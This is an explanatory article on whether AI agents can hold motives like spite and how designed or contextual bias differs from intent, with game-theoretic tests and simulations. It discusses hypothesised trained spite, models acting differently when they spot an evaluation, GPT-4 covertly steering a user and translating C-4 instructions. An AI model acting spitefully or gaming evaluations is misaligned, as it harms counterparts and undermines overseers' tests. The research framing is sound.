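# Whether AI agents can have motives such as spite, and how designed bias differs from intent

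## What spite, punishment, bias and intent mean

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over many steps rather than only answering questions. AI agents write and publish code, send messages, place orders and play games for money, and some of their actions harm people. When a person does harm, others ask about the motive, which is the state that explains why the person acted, such as a desire for some outcome. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether an AI agent can have a motive. Spite is especially hard to attribute because a harmful act usually has several other explanations.

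Suppose a company has an AI agent that buys its parts. The agent asks a supplier for a discount, the supplier refuses, and the agent cancels an order it had already placed there. The cancellation costs the company a $100 fee and the supplier $500 in lost profit. The agent may have wanted the supplier to lose money, which would be spite. It may have been trying to get the supplier to accept its next request, which would be deterrence. It may have been following a built-in rule, written by someone at the company, to cancel all orders with any supplier that refuses a discount. Or it may have found the same parts for much less elsewhere, in which case the supplier's loss was a side effect that played no part in its choice.

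The record of that one cancellation could look the same in every case, but the agents would behave differently afterwards. An agent that cancels to deter will stop once the company has no further business with the supplier, while a spiteful agent may not. An agent following the rule will cancel even when the supplier refused by mistake. The company can easily delete the rule, and it can discourage deterrence by changing what the agent stands to gain, but a preference left by training could survive both changes. Whoever wrote the rule chose it and can be held responsible for it. If the preference came from training and nobody foresaw it, blame depends on what the developer should have tested.

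### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Whoever deploys the model adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Training and the system prompt together set the persona, the character that the model enacts. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a browser or a payment account and run it in a loop, in which the model writes out an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as new text. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe an agent that is asked to buy a cinema ticket and checks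 schedules and reviews, without being explicitly told to, before it pays. They note that humans still supply most of the end goals, while the system forms the sub-goals. A harmful act can therefore start from the training text, the scores, the system prompt, the user's goal or a sub-goal that nobody specified.

### Senses of spite

In biology, a spiteful act lowers the lifetime fitness of both the individual that performs it and the individual that suffers it. This usage goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, whose rule states that natural selection favours a social trait when

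−C + RB > 0

Here C is the fitness the actor loses, B is the effect on the recipient's fitness, and R is the genetic relatedness between them. For spite, C is positive and B is negative, so the left side can exceed zero only if R is negative. If the actor loses 1 unit of fitness and the recipient loses 5, R must be below −0.2.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) explain in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that relatedness (R) is negative when the victim is less genetically similar to the actor than are the bystanders who gain when the victim drops out of the competition. An animal that harms its neighbours at random has an R of zero toward them, so selection favours random harm only when it benefits the actor, which makes the trait selfish. Their main example is the "super-territory", a territory larger than its holder needs.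 Earlier researchers called it spiteful because it shuts others out, but Patel and colleagues reanalysed the original model and found that the holder's own offspring benefit from the reduced competition. The biological definition of spite doesn't refer to a mind, and their model applies to bacteria as well as to birds.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite by what an agent wants. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, they call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has a terminal preference for frustrating the preferences of others. A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. They distinguish several forms:

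- Generalised spite is a preference for frustrating other agents as such. A buying agent with this preference would like any supplier to lose money.
- Vengefulness is a preference for harming agents that seem to have done wrong or broken a norm. Only the supplier that refused would be a target.
- Group-specific spite is a preference for harming agents associated with a particular group, such as suppliers from one country.

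This definition does not require the spiteful agent to give anything up. Nor does it specify where the preference came from, though Macé and colleagues suggest that one possible source is training that rewards agents for outscoring one another. They worry that spite could persist while other features of behaviour change, because agents tend to preserve their preferences. This sense of spite fits AI agents best because they have no genetic relatives and the definition does not assume that they feel anything.

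In ordinary speech, spite also means felt ill will, such as resentment or pleasure in somebody else's loss. Feeling and preference can occur separately. A person may resent a colleague for years and never wish to act on it, and an agent could in principle rank a rival's loss above its own gain without any feeling. The feeling is hard to establish even in humans. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) points out that brain-imaging studies have found activity in reward regions while people punish others. This activity may reflect pleasure, but it could equally reflect the hope that punishment will improve future conduct, because the same regions respond to distant expected rewards.

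Psychologists often define spite by both the loss it causes and the motive behind it. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, treat spite as behaviour that leaves both parties worse off in the short term and in which the harm is the end in itself. On this definition, the cancelled order might be spite, but a cancellation that cost the company nothing would not be, even if the agent had the same preference.

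### Punishment and retaliation

Punishment is harm that someone imposes in response to a perceived wrong. It is instrumental if the punisher wants to change future behaviour, and retributive if the punisher wants the harm for its own sake. Retributive punishment is therefore a conditional kind of spite, which Macé and colleagues call vengefulness, while instrumental punishment is not spite. Watson and colleagues, however, reserve the word "punishment" for harm meant to change what the target does later. Retaliation is a more neutral word for any harm directed back at whoever harmed or refused the agent, whatever the reason, so an observer can call the cancelled order retaliation once it is clear that the refusal prompted it.

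Watson and colleagues illustrate the difference between punishment and spite with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys removed a partner's food when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But the capuchin result also fits a dislike of inequality, which is a preference about the gap between two payoffs and gives no reason to harm a partner who has less.

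Competition is another possible explanation for behaviour that looks spiteful. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, reviewed laboratory and field evidence and argued that people often punish to equalise or raise their own position relative to the target, which can increase their payoff or status. An AI agent rewarded for finishing first in a game has the same reason to harm its opponents, as a means of winning.

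### Designed and contextual bias

Bias here means a difference in treatment, and it doesn't require ill will. Designed bias is a difference that someone chose to build in through a rule, an instruction or a training target. For example, the company might tell its buying agent to offer foreign suppliers worse payment terms, and there would probably be a written record of that choice. Contextual bias is a difference in a model's output caused by a detail of the context that is irrelevant to the task, whether or not anyone chose that difference. For example, the agent might draft a colder letter to a supplier because of the owner's surname.

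"Designed" describes where a difference came from, and "contextual" describes what in the input triggers it, so both words can apply to the same behaviour. An experimenter can detect contextual bias by changing only the surname and comparing many outputs. This does not show whether anyone designed the difference, and evidence of that has to come from the system prompt, the training data, the scoring instructions or the people who wrote them.

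An AI agent can also produce biased output without aiming to harm anyone. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which implicit associations, or learned links such as one between a group and a trait, predicted discriminatory decisions. Such a link can lower a group's chances even if the agent has no preference for lowering them.

Prejudice and spite can still be causally connected. *Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) presents a mathematical model based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Simulated players offer and demand either a high share (0.5) or a low one (0.1), and a strategy counts as "spiteful" if it combines a low offer with a high demand. Prejudiced players shift their offers and demands in favour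 of their own type and against the other type. When that shift exceeds 0.2, the share of players with a spiteful strategy jumps abruptly. The simulated players consist only of a type and a strategy, so "spite" describes a pattern in their play rather than a motive. Researchers who find a spiteful pattern in a language model's play should be similarly cautious about inferring a motive from it.

### A formula for spite

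Economists can express a preference for other people's losses as a weight in an agent's utility, the quantity that the agent acts to maximise:

U = own payoff − β × other's payoff

An agent with β = 0 is selfish in the economist's sense, meaning that it cares only about its own payoff. An agent with a positive β gains utility when the other player loses, and one with a negative β is altruistic. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) used a linear payoff of this general form to estimate how altruism and spite vary among people. In Levine's model, the weight also depends on what a player believes about the opponent's weight, so the same person can treat generous and spiteful opponents differently.

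Papers use different notation for spite. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) writes the payoff as (1 − α) × own payoff − α × the sum of the others' payoffs, where α = 0 means pure selfishness and α = 1 means the player's only goal is to reduce everyone else's profit. Dividing by 1 − α gives own payoff − β × the sum of the others' payoffs, with β = α/(1 − α). The paper's example is a bidder who is losing an auction and keeps bidding to make the winner pay more. *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes* (2012) uses the opposite sign, so a spiteful bidder has a negative β.

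Take a game in which an agent may pay 1 point to remove 5 points from another player. If it pays, its own payoff falls by 1 and the other's falls by 5, so its utility changes by

ΔU = −1 + 5β

A selfish agent would lose 1 unit of utility by paying, so it declines. At β = 0.2 the agent is indifferent, and above 0.2 it pays. With β = 0.3, for example, paying raises its utility by 0.5. The cancelled order has the same structure, with each unit equal to $100.

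Now let the game continue. Suppose that the payment makes the other player more cooperative and earns the agent G extra points later. Leaving aside any change in the other player's later payoffs, the sum becomes

ΔU = −1 + 5β + G

A selfish agent now pays whenever G is more than 1. The two terms can also lead to payment together. If G is 0.5, an agent with a β of only 0.11 will pay. A payment in the middle of a long game therefore shows, at most, that 5β + G is greater than 1, not how much each term contributed.

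### The final-round test

An experimenter can separate the two terms by making the round final and anonymous. G is then zero, because there is no later play to influence and the agent cannot carry its reputation into another game. A selfish agent that punished in every earlier round to keep the other player in line will stop, while an agent with β above 0.2 will keep punishing. The round must be anonymous as well as final, since an agent that other players can identify might still profit in its next game from being known as dangerous.

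An experimenter can estimate β more closely by varying how many points an agent can remove by giving up one of its own. If it can remove k points, the threshold is β = 1/k. Watson and colleagues let participants give up 1 point to remove 3 from an anonymous partner in a one-shot game, so the threshold was one third. An agent that gives up a point to remove 5 but not to remove 3 behaves as though its β lies between 0.2 and 0.33.

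This test misses some kinds of spite. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise their own payoff first and, only among options that are equally good for themselves, prefer those that leave others with less. Such an agent never gives up any of its own payoff to harm others, so its spite shows only when harming them doesn't reduce that payoff. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost and without the victims being able to observe it. Most participants either did no harm or imposed the maximum.

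Watson and colleagues criticise experiments that offer only harm or inaction, since some participants may choose harm because it is more interesting than doing nothing. Their own game also let participants pay to raise the partner's score, and participants tended toward altruism overall.

A payment in the last round also leaves open what kind of preference lies behind it. It might be generalised spite, vengeance, a dislike of inequality or a wish to rank first. And if the target learns of the punishment, the punisher may hope that the target will treat other people better afterwards. Crockett and colleagues designed an experiment to pull several of these motives apart in humans. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, who received a multiple of the money and could return 0%, 25% or 50% of it to one of them. The punisher could then spend money to reduce the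 trustee's payoff, at 0.10 francs for every 0.20 removed. In the open condition the trustee learned about the punishment. In the hidden condition the trustee lost the money but had no way of finding out that punishment was the reason. In a control condition a computer chose the amounts returned, so the trustee was not responsible for them. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

| Motive | Open punishment | Hidden punishment | Computer made the choice |
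|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More after unfair returns | No difference | No difference |
| Retribution | More after unfair returns | More after unfair returns | No difference |
| Payoff-based, such as dislike of inequality | More after unfair returns | More after unfair returns | More after unfair returns |

The 111 punishers each played 54 one-shot games. They punished unfair returns more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden, and they punished a trustee's deliberate unfairness more than the same amount chosen by the computer. Crockett and colleagues concluded that people will pay for retribution alone. Participants also spent more when the trustee would learn of the punishment, which could equally reflect a further wish to deter or a wish to hurt the trustee's feelings. Crockett and colleagues list spite among the payoff-based motives, whereas Macé and colleagues also count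 retribution as spite. An agent with a fixed β would fit none of the rows, because it would pay to punish fair returns as readily as unfair ones.

The test needs more care when applied to an AI agent. A program instructed to "always punish a refusal" will also pay to punish in the final round, so payment there counts against deterrence but doesn't establish a preference. The agent must also have the information that the round is the last and take it into account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cautions on its Alignment Science Blog that a model may behave differently if it recognises a situation as an evaluation.

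### The guaranteed-outcome test

The final-round test is about preferences, and intention is narrower. An agent intends an outcome when it acts in order to bring that outcome about, not when it merely causes it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test of whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been certain anyway.

Their basic definition compares two actions. An agent intended to cause outcome o by action a if some other action a′ would have been just as good for the agent, on the condition that a′ was also certain to produce o. In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to receive the money in any case, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to collect the insurance. If the car were going to burn in any case, he would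 still light the fire. Destroying the car was therefore not part of his intention, even though he knew that it would happen. (Lawyers call the intention to get the money direct intent, and some legal standards also cover almost certain side effects under the name of indirect intent.)

Ward and colleagues then refine the definition, because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these would be enough to make her give. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes. An agent with policy π, meaning its rule for choosing actions, intends the outcomes O in a particular situation if O belongs to a larger or equal set Y for which some alternative policy π′ satisfies

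expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y held at the values it takes under π

The definition holds Y fixed only in a specified set of situations, which must include the one in question. It also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or situations would satisfy the inequality. This excludes incidental side effects, such as the charity newsletter that Alice starts to receive, and outcomes that would have occurred by luck.

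For the cancelled order, the test separates intended harm from a side effect. Suppose the supplier will lose $500 whatever the agent does. An agent that wanted cheaper parts still cancels, so the loss was a side effect. A spiteful agent keeps the order and saves the company the $100 fee, so it intended the loss. But an agent that cancels to deter the supplier may also keep the order, if the loss will deter the supplier anyway. That agent used the harm as a means, and Ward and colleagues count necessary means as intended. To separate deterrence from spite, suppose instead that the supplier is guaranteed to accept the next request. An agent that wanted compliance would then have no reason to cancel, but a spiteful agent still would.

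Researchers rarely know what an AI system represents about the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the system's behaviour changes when the outcome is fixed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses an optimal policy, however the environment changes, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. They applied the behavioural version to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In one trial, the system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana", and it responded to a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user's message already contained the word, but continued when the user suggested an apple instead. By this definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend "apple".

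In the same trial, GPT-4 had the intention because a person had written it into the system prompt, so design and intention are compatible. A company could likewise instruct an agent to make sure that a certain group fares worse, and the agent might pass the test for intending that result. The person who wrote the instruction would then be the source of both the designed bias and the intended harm.

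Ward and colleagues report a case in which their test gives a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, their definition of intent implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since it stopped helping once that outcome was certain. But GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the added sentence named it, or the sentence may have changed how GPT-4 balanced helpfulness against harmlessness. In either case, the sentence did more than make the outcome certain, and almost any change to a language model's prompt can have such additional effects.

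The behavioural version also applies very widely. A thermostat meets it, because it stops heating when something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts in this way, and they consider this more appropriate the better the system fits the model of a rational, utility-maximising agent. They say it is unclear how well language models fit that model.

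### When a machine has a motive

Suppose an AI agent pays to harm a victim in a hidden final round, but stops paying when the victim's loss is certain. Whether the agent has a spiteful motive depends on how we define "motive".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is a reliable way to predict what it does. He called this the intentional stance. In his view, once the ascription predicts well enough, no hidden fact could make it false. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adopts the stance more cautiously. It describes AI systems as behaving as if they had beliefs and goals, but makes no strong claim about their minds. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that such talk is only a useful heuristic and that the systems are really mechanisms. A follower of Dennett can accept that they are mechanisms, since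 human brains are too.

On this view, the evidence for a motive is successful prediction in new situations. If the hypothesis that β is about 0.3 predicts an agent's choices across many prices, partners and games, and no simpler description does as well, then the agent has a spiteful preference. If one fixed rule predicts the same choices, attributing a preference doesn't improve the prediction. Inconsistency is evidence against a preference, so a spiteful choice that disappears when someone rewords the question is poor evidence of a motive in Dennett's sense. Language models are often inconsistent. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* mentions a 2025 study that tested models on trade-offs and found that most lack a unified preference structure.

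Other philosophers think a motive must be an internal state with the right causal role, not just a useful assumption for predicting behaviour. On this view, a desire represents a goal and combines with beliefs to produce action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several versions of this idea to language agents, in which a language model uses memories and plans written in ordinary sentences. It starts with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires must have content that can be true or satisfied, must cause behaviour, and must mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. A language agent's stored sentences seem to meet these conditions. If an agent's notes contain a plan to get back at the supplier, and it cancels the order because of that plan, it has something that works much as a desire does. The paper concedes that psychofunctionalists, who take the relevant causal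 role from the scientific psychology of humans, may disagree because the internal workings of language agents and humans differ so much.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency that people ascribe to them. It argues that even if a language model's words refer to things in the world because the model maps its internal states onto the world, it does not follow that the model does this mapping intentionally or has any mental properties.

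People who hold the causal-role view would want to look inside the system and intervene. They could delete the plan from the agent's notes and see whether the agent still cancels orders. They could also use steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern of internal activity in a model to see how its behaviour changes. If a pattern represents harm to the supplier, and strengthening it makes the agent accept larger losses to cause that harm, the pattern plays part of the causal role of a desire. Some researchers would then attribute the desire to the persona rather than to the model that enacts it.

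On the strictest view, spite requires feeling, so an agent without resentment or satisfaction might act out spite without being spiteful. Chai and Railton take a similar view of personality traits, though they are willing to grant agency to fairly simple machines. They write that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and affect, and so only simulate traits such as supportiveness. They distinguish access consciousness, the capacity to represent one's own states and use them to guide action, from phenomenal consciousness, which consists of experiences such as pains and pleasures. They think AI systems that model themselves may have the beginnings of access consciousness. They see little reason at present to credit AI agents with phenomenal consciousness, but admit that very little is known about its physical basis.

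Someone who holds this view would not accept a payment in a final round as proof, however often an experimenter repeated it. They would not accept a statement such as "I am angry with this supplier" either, because a model trained on human writing can produce that sentence whether or not it feels anything. They would need a theory of which physical or functional processes give rise to experience, along with signs of those processes in the machine, and no such theory is generally accepted. Statements about motives are weak evidence even from humans. Crockett and colleagues asked their participants why they had punished, and the average rating was 3.06 out of 5 for deterrence and 1.75 for retribution. The deterrence ratings correlated with how people had behaved, but the retribution ratings did not predict any aspect of their punishment.

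## Programs built to retaliate

Some programs retaliate because a person wrote a rule that makes them do so. The best-known examples come from tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited researchers to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

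In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Over many rounds, a program can make defection less attractive by responding to it. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted and which won both tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The economist James Friedman entered a harsher rule, which game theorists call grim trigger. It cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every remaining round.

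### When grim trigger sustains cooperation

Suppose that both players use grim trigger and one of them considers defecting. Whether defection pays depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Cooperating forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

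A player who defects gets 5 points now. The other player then defects in every later round, and the best reply is to defect as well, for 1 point a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting is worth 9. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the threat doesn't deter defection.

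This derivation assumes that both players care only about their own points. The threat is still credible, because a selfish player who expects the other to defect forever gets 1 point a round by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Grim trigger can therefore deter defection even when neither player wants the other to lose points.

### One mistaken defection

The calculation also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose that the first player defects by accident in round 2. The table gives the points of the first and second player in each round:

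| Round | Two Tit for Tat players | Two grim trigger players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 (mistake) | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 4 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

After one mistake, the Tit for Tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round. A second mistake can leave them both defecting, at 1 point each, until another mistake breaks the pattern. The grim trigger players drop to 1 point a round after one mistake and never recover. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

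A match between the two programs looks even more like spite. If Tit for Tat defects once by mistake, it cooperates again in the next round, and both players would return to 3 points a round if grim trigger cooperated too. Instead, grim trigger defects and gets 5 points in that round, and then both players get 1 point a round for the rest of the game. In a long game, grim trigger loses far more than it gained by defecting, and it imposes a similar loss on a partner that defected only by mistake. A person who did this to a colleague would seem vindictive, but grim trigger is only a few lines of code. It stores whether the other player has ever defected, but it doesn't record either player's points or predict future rounds.

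### Where the purpose lies

Someone who writes a grim trigger program may well have a purpose, such as deterring defection. But the program would make the same moves if the programmer had wanted to see opponents lose. It would also make them in a game with a δ of 0.3, where the threat doesn't work. An observer therefore can't infer the programmer's reason for writing the rule from the program's play.

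The purpose might instead lie in the rule itself. The guaranteed-outcome test of Ward and colleagues checks whether a system's behaviour changes when an outcome is certain anyway. Tit for Tat never defects if the other player is certain to cooperate in every round. By the behavioural version of the test, its defections could therefore count as intended to bring about cooperation, in the thin sense that a thermostat intends to warm a room. Once a defection has occurred, Grim trigger fails this test, since it keeps defecting even when the other player's future cooperation is guaranteed. It also keeps defecting when the other player's loss is guaranteed, so the test doesn't reveal an intention to harm either.

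It makes most sense to attribute the purpose to the author rather than the program, because the rule alone is enough to predict every move. If a random process had generated the same code and nobody had chosen to use it, the program would still retaliate, but there would be no purpose behind it.

### Claude's ability to end conversations

Developers of language models also decide how their products respond to mistreatment. In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat applications. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes this mainly as part of exploratory work on AI welfare. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, and it wants low-cost ways to reduce risks to Claude's welfare in case it can have any. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against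 harmful tasks and apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it to.

Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to create a new branch. The threshold seems to be high. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter describes trying to trigger the feature, but the model kept chatting.

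Claude's ability to end a conversation would be a weak punishment. A company that wanted to deter abuse could suspend the user's account, and one that wanted retribution would have little reason to let the user resume from an edited message. The feature's stated purpose is to spare the model a potentially distressing exchange, and ending the exchange achieves that whether or not the user loses anything. This is closer to hanging up on an abusive caller. It may still deter some people, since a user who values a long conversation has a reason to behave better if Claude warns that it may end.

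Anthropic's reason for letting Claude end conversations doesn't determine how a particular model uses that ability. If an abusive user apologised and changed the subject, and Claude ended the conversation anyway, protection from further abuse would be a less convincing explanation, and an experimenter could reasonably check for something like vengefulness.

The feature's present status is harder to establish because Anthropic publishes only some of Claude's instructions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the published prompts of two later models. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 allowed the model, when mistreated, to end a conversation after a single warning. The replacement text, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), contains nothing about ending conversations. Under it, the model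 needn't apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude and should not become more submissive when they are abusive.

When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the feature, however, it described rules much like those of August 2025, with several attempts at redirection and then a clear warning. It attributed them to a separate, unpublished set of instructions for the tool. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but other evidence also suggests that the feature survives. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. It lists the ability of some Claude models to end conversations with abusive users among the steps that Anthropic took partly out of consideration for Claude's wellbeing.

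### Four routes to spite

In all these cases, a person wrote the rule or supplied the tool. Training could also produce spite that no one programmed. Macé and colleagues describe four ways this might happen, which they offer as hypotheses rather than observations of existing systems.

The first is that spite can serve as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will bear large costs in a conflict, they may give in to its demands, and training may then favour the preference that makes the agent so stubborn. Macé and colleagues mention games like Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Swapping the two lowest payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma produces such a game. Both drivers get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A selfish driver who expects the other to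 go straight will swerve. A spiteful driver, who subtracts β times the other's payoff from their own, compares

swerving: 1 − 5β

crashing: 0

and prefers to crash if β is greater than 0.2. A selfish rival who knows this will swerve, and the spiteful driver will collect 5 points without a crash. Training that rewards only points could therefore favour a preference for something other than points. The advantage depends on the rival recognising the spite and not sharing it, since two such drivers would crash and get nothing.

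Training can also reward spite directly, even if the spite has no effect on how others behave. Suppose two agents have 10 points each and developers keep only the higher scorer. An agent that gives up 1 point to remove 5 from its rival wins by 9 to 5. If the developers judged each agent by its own total, the same sacrifice would only lower its score. For this reason, Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance. They also suggest replacing zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, when other tasks would teach the same skills.

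The third route is imitation. If a developer trains a model on demonstrations by people who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it, the model may learn to prefer retaliation, because that preference would fit the examples well. The people need not be spiteful themselves. Macé and colleagues give the example of negotiators, who often overestimate how far the other side's gain must be their own loss. A negotiator who makes this mistake may oppose a concession because they believe it would hurt their own side. A model trained on that negotiator's choices could learn to oppose such concessions without learning the mistaken belief. Developers could filter such examples out of the data or tell the people who provide demonstrations what to avoid.

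Finally, training may produce an agent that behaves well in familiar situations but generalises badly. For example, if all the agents in training learn to cooperate under grim trigger's threat of permanent retaliation, the retaliation never occurs, so training cannot select against its harshness. The first accidental defection after deployment could then set off the retaliation. Macé and colleagues add that a preference for harming defectors may be simpler to learn than a policy that calculates which punishments are worthwhile. They see a possible parallel in people, citing a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues which suggests that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

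### Punishment that spreads by selection

Researchers can use simulations to watch punishment or spite spread through a population. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) models a public goods game in which agents in groups of four decide how much to contribute to a common project. Each unit contributed returns 1.6 units to the group, or 0.4 to each member, so everyone is better off if all contribute, but each agent keeps more by contributing nothing. After seeing the contributions, an agent can spend 1 unit to remove 3 from another member.

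Each simulated agent has a level of contribution, m, and a propensity to punish, k. If agent i contributed more than agent j, it spends

k × (mᵢ − mⱼ)

on punishing j. With a k of 0.2, an agent that contributed 10 units more than another would spend 2 units to remove 6. All agents start with no tendency to contribute or punish. Agents that run out of money die, and the simulation replaces them with new agents whose traits come from the survivors, with small random changes.

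Hetzer and Sornette compared five kinds of agent, which change k during their lives under different circumstances. One kind is purely self-regarding, and the others dislike some form of unequal or unfair outcome. Agents that dislike unfairness only when it disadvantages them change k by a small random amount when they have contributed at least as much as the others but earned no more than them. In populations of these agents, punishment emerged and k settled at about 0.2, which matches the behaviour of people in laboratory experiments.

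Hetzer and Sornette designed much of the model, although nobody set k to 0.2. Their formula directs punishment only at those who contribute less, and leaves out the punishment of generous contributors that also occurs in the laboratory. They also didn't let k fall below zero, so random changes alone would produce some punishment. The close match with human behaviour is therefore more informative than the fact that punishment appeared. It suggests that a dislike of being treated unfairly is enough to explain the strength of punishment, though other preferences might explain it too.

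In the prejudice model of Patra and colleagues, selection can favour a strategy they call spiteful, in which a player offers little and demands a lot. At each step, one player reproduces and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. Players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. In 5% of cases, the offspring has a different strategy from its parent. Patra and colleagues ran this process with populations of 10, 20 and 100. At a prejudice level of 0.25, stronger selection made spiteful strategies more common, but at 0.15 it made them rarer.

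The model's arithmetic helps explain this difference. Prejudiced players raise their low offers and reduce their high demands when they meet their own type. With a low offer of 0.1, a high demand of 0.5 and a prejudice level of 0.25, two spiteful players offer each other 0.35 and demand only 0.25, so they make a deal. With a prejudice level of 0.15, they offer 0.25 and demand 0.35, so the deal fails and both get nothing. The strategy can therefore spread partly because its players are generous to one another and harsh to outsiders.

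### Would an agent without spite be exploitable?

If spite can work as a commitment device, removing it may put an AI system at a disadvantage. Macé and colleagues worry that less scrupulous competitors might make worse offers to a system with good aims if they perceive it as less spiteful. In the Chicken example, a driver whose β falls from 0.3 to zero would swerve for a rival who was certain to go straight.

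Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small. Reducing an agent's spite makes it exploitable only if others notice and respond, and competitors may know little about what shaped its preferences or may already have committed to a course of action. The researchers also think that reducing spite is most likely to matter when developers have failed to give a system the aims they intended, and in that case a weaker bargaining position for the system is less of a concern. They conclude that reducing spite is "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

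Their first reply also limits the commitment route. If competitors can't detect an agent's spite, it doesn't make them more compliant, so training against them would not favour spite for that reason. The worry is most serious if opponents can inspect an agent or have seen many of its past decisions.

An agent can also lose its spite and still be able to punish. Selfish players can sustain cooperation with grim trigger whenever δ is at least 0.5, and a milder rule could limit the damage from mistakes. The difficult cases are those where an agent loses more by carrying out a threat than it can recover later, as in a single game of Chicken. Macé and colleagues want agents to sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and say developers still need good tests to distinguish this from spite.

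### Rules, selected dispositions and terminal preferences

A rule, a selected disposition and a terminal preference can all produce the same retaliation, but they lead to different behavior when the situation changes. Suppose an experimenter gives players in a repeated game a new button that removes 5 points from a defector and 1 point from the player who presses it. A player following grim trigger never presses it, because that rule covers only cooperating and defecting. Hetzer and Sornette's agents have a disposition whose strength emerged through adaptation and selection, but they can express it only through the model's punishment formula, so they would not press the button either. An agent with a strong enough terminal preference for harming defectors would press it, even in the final round and even if it had never seen the button before.

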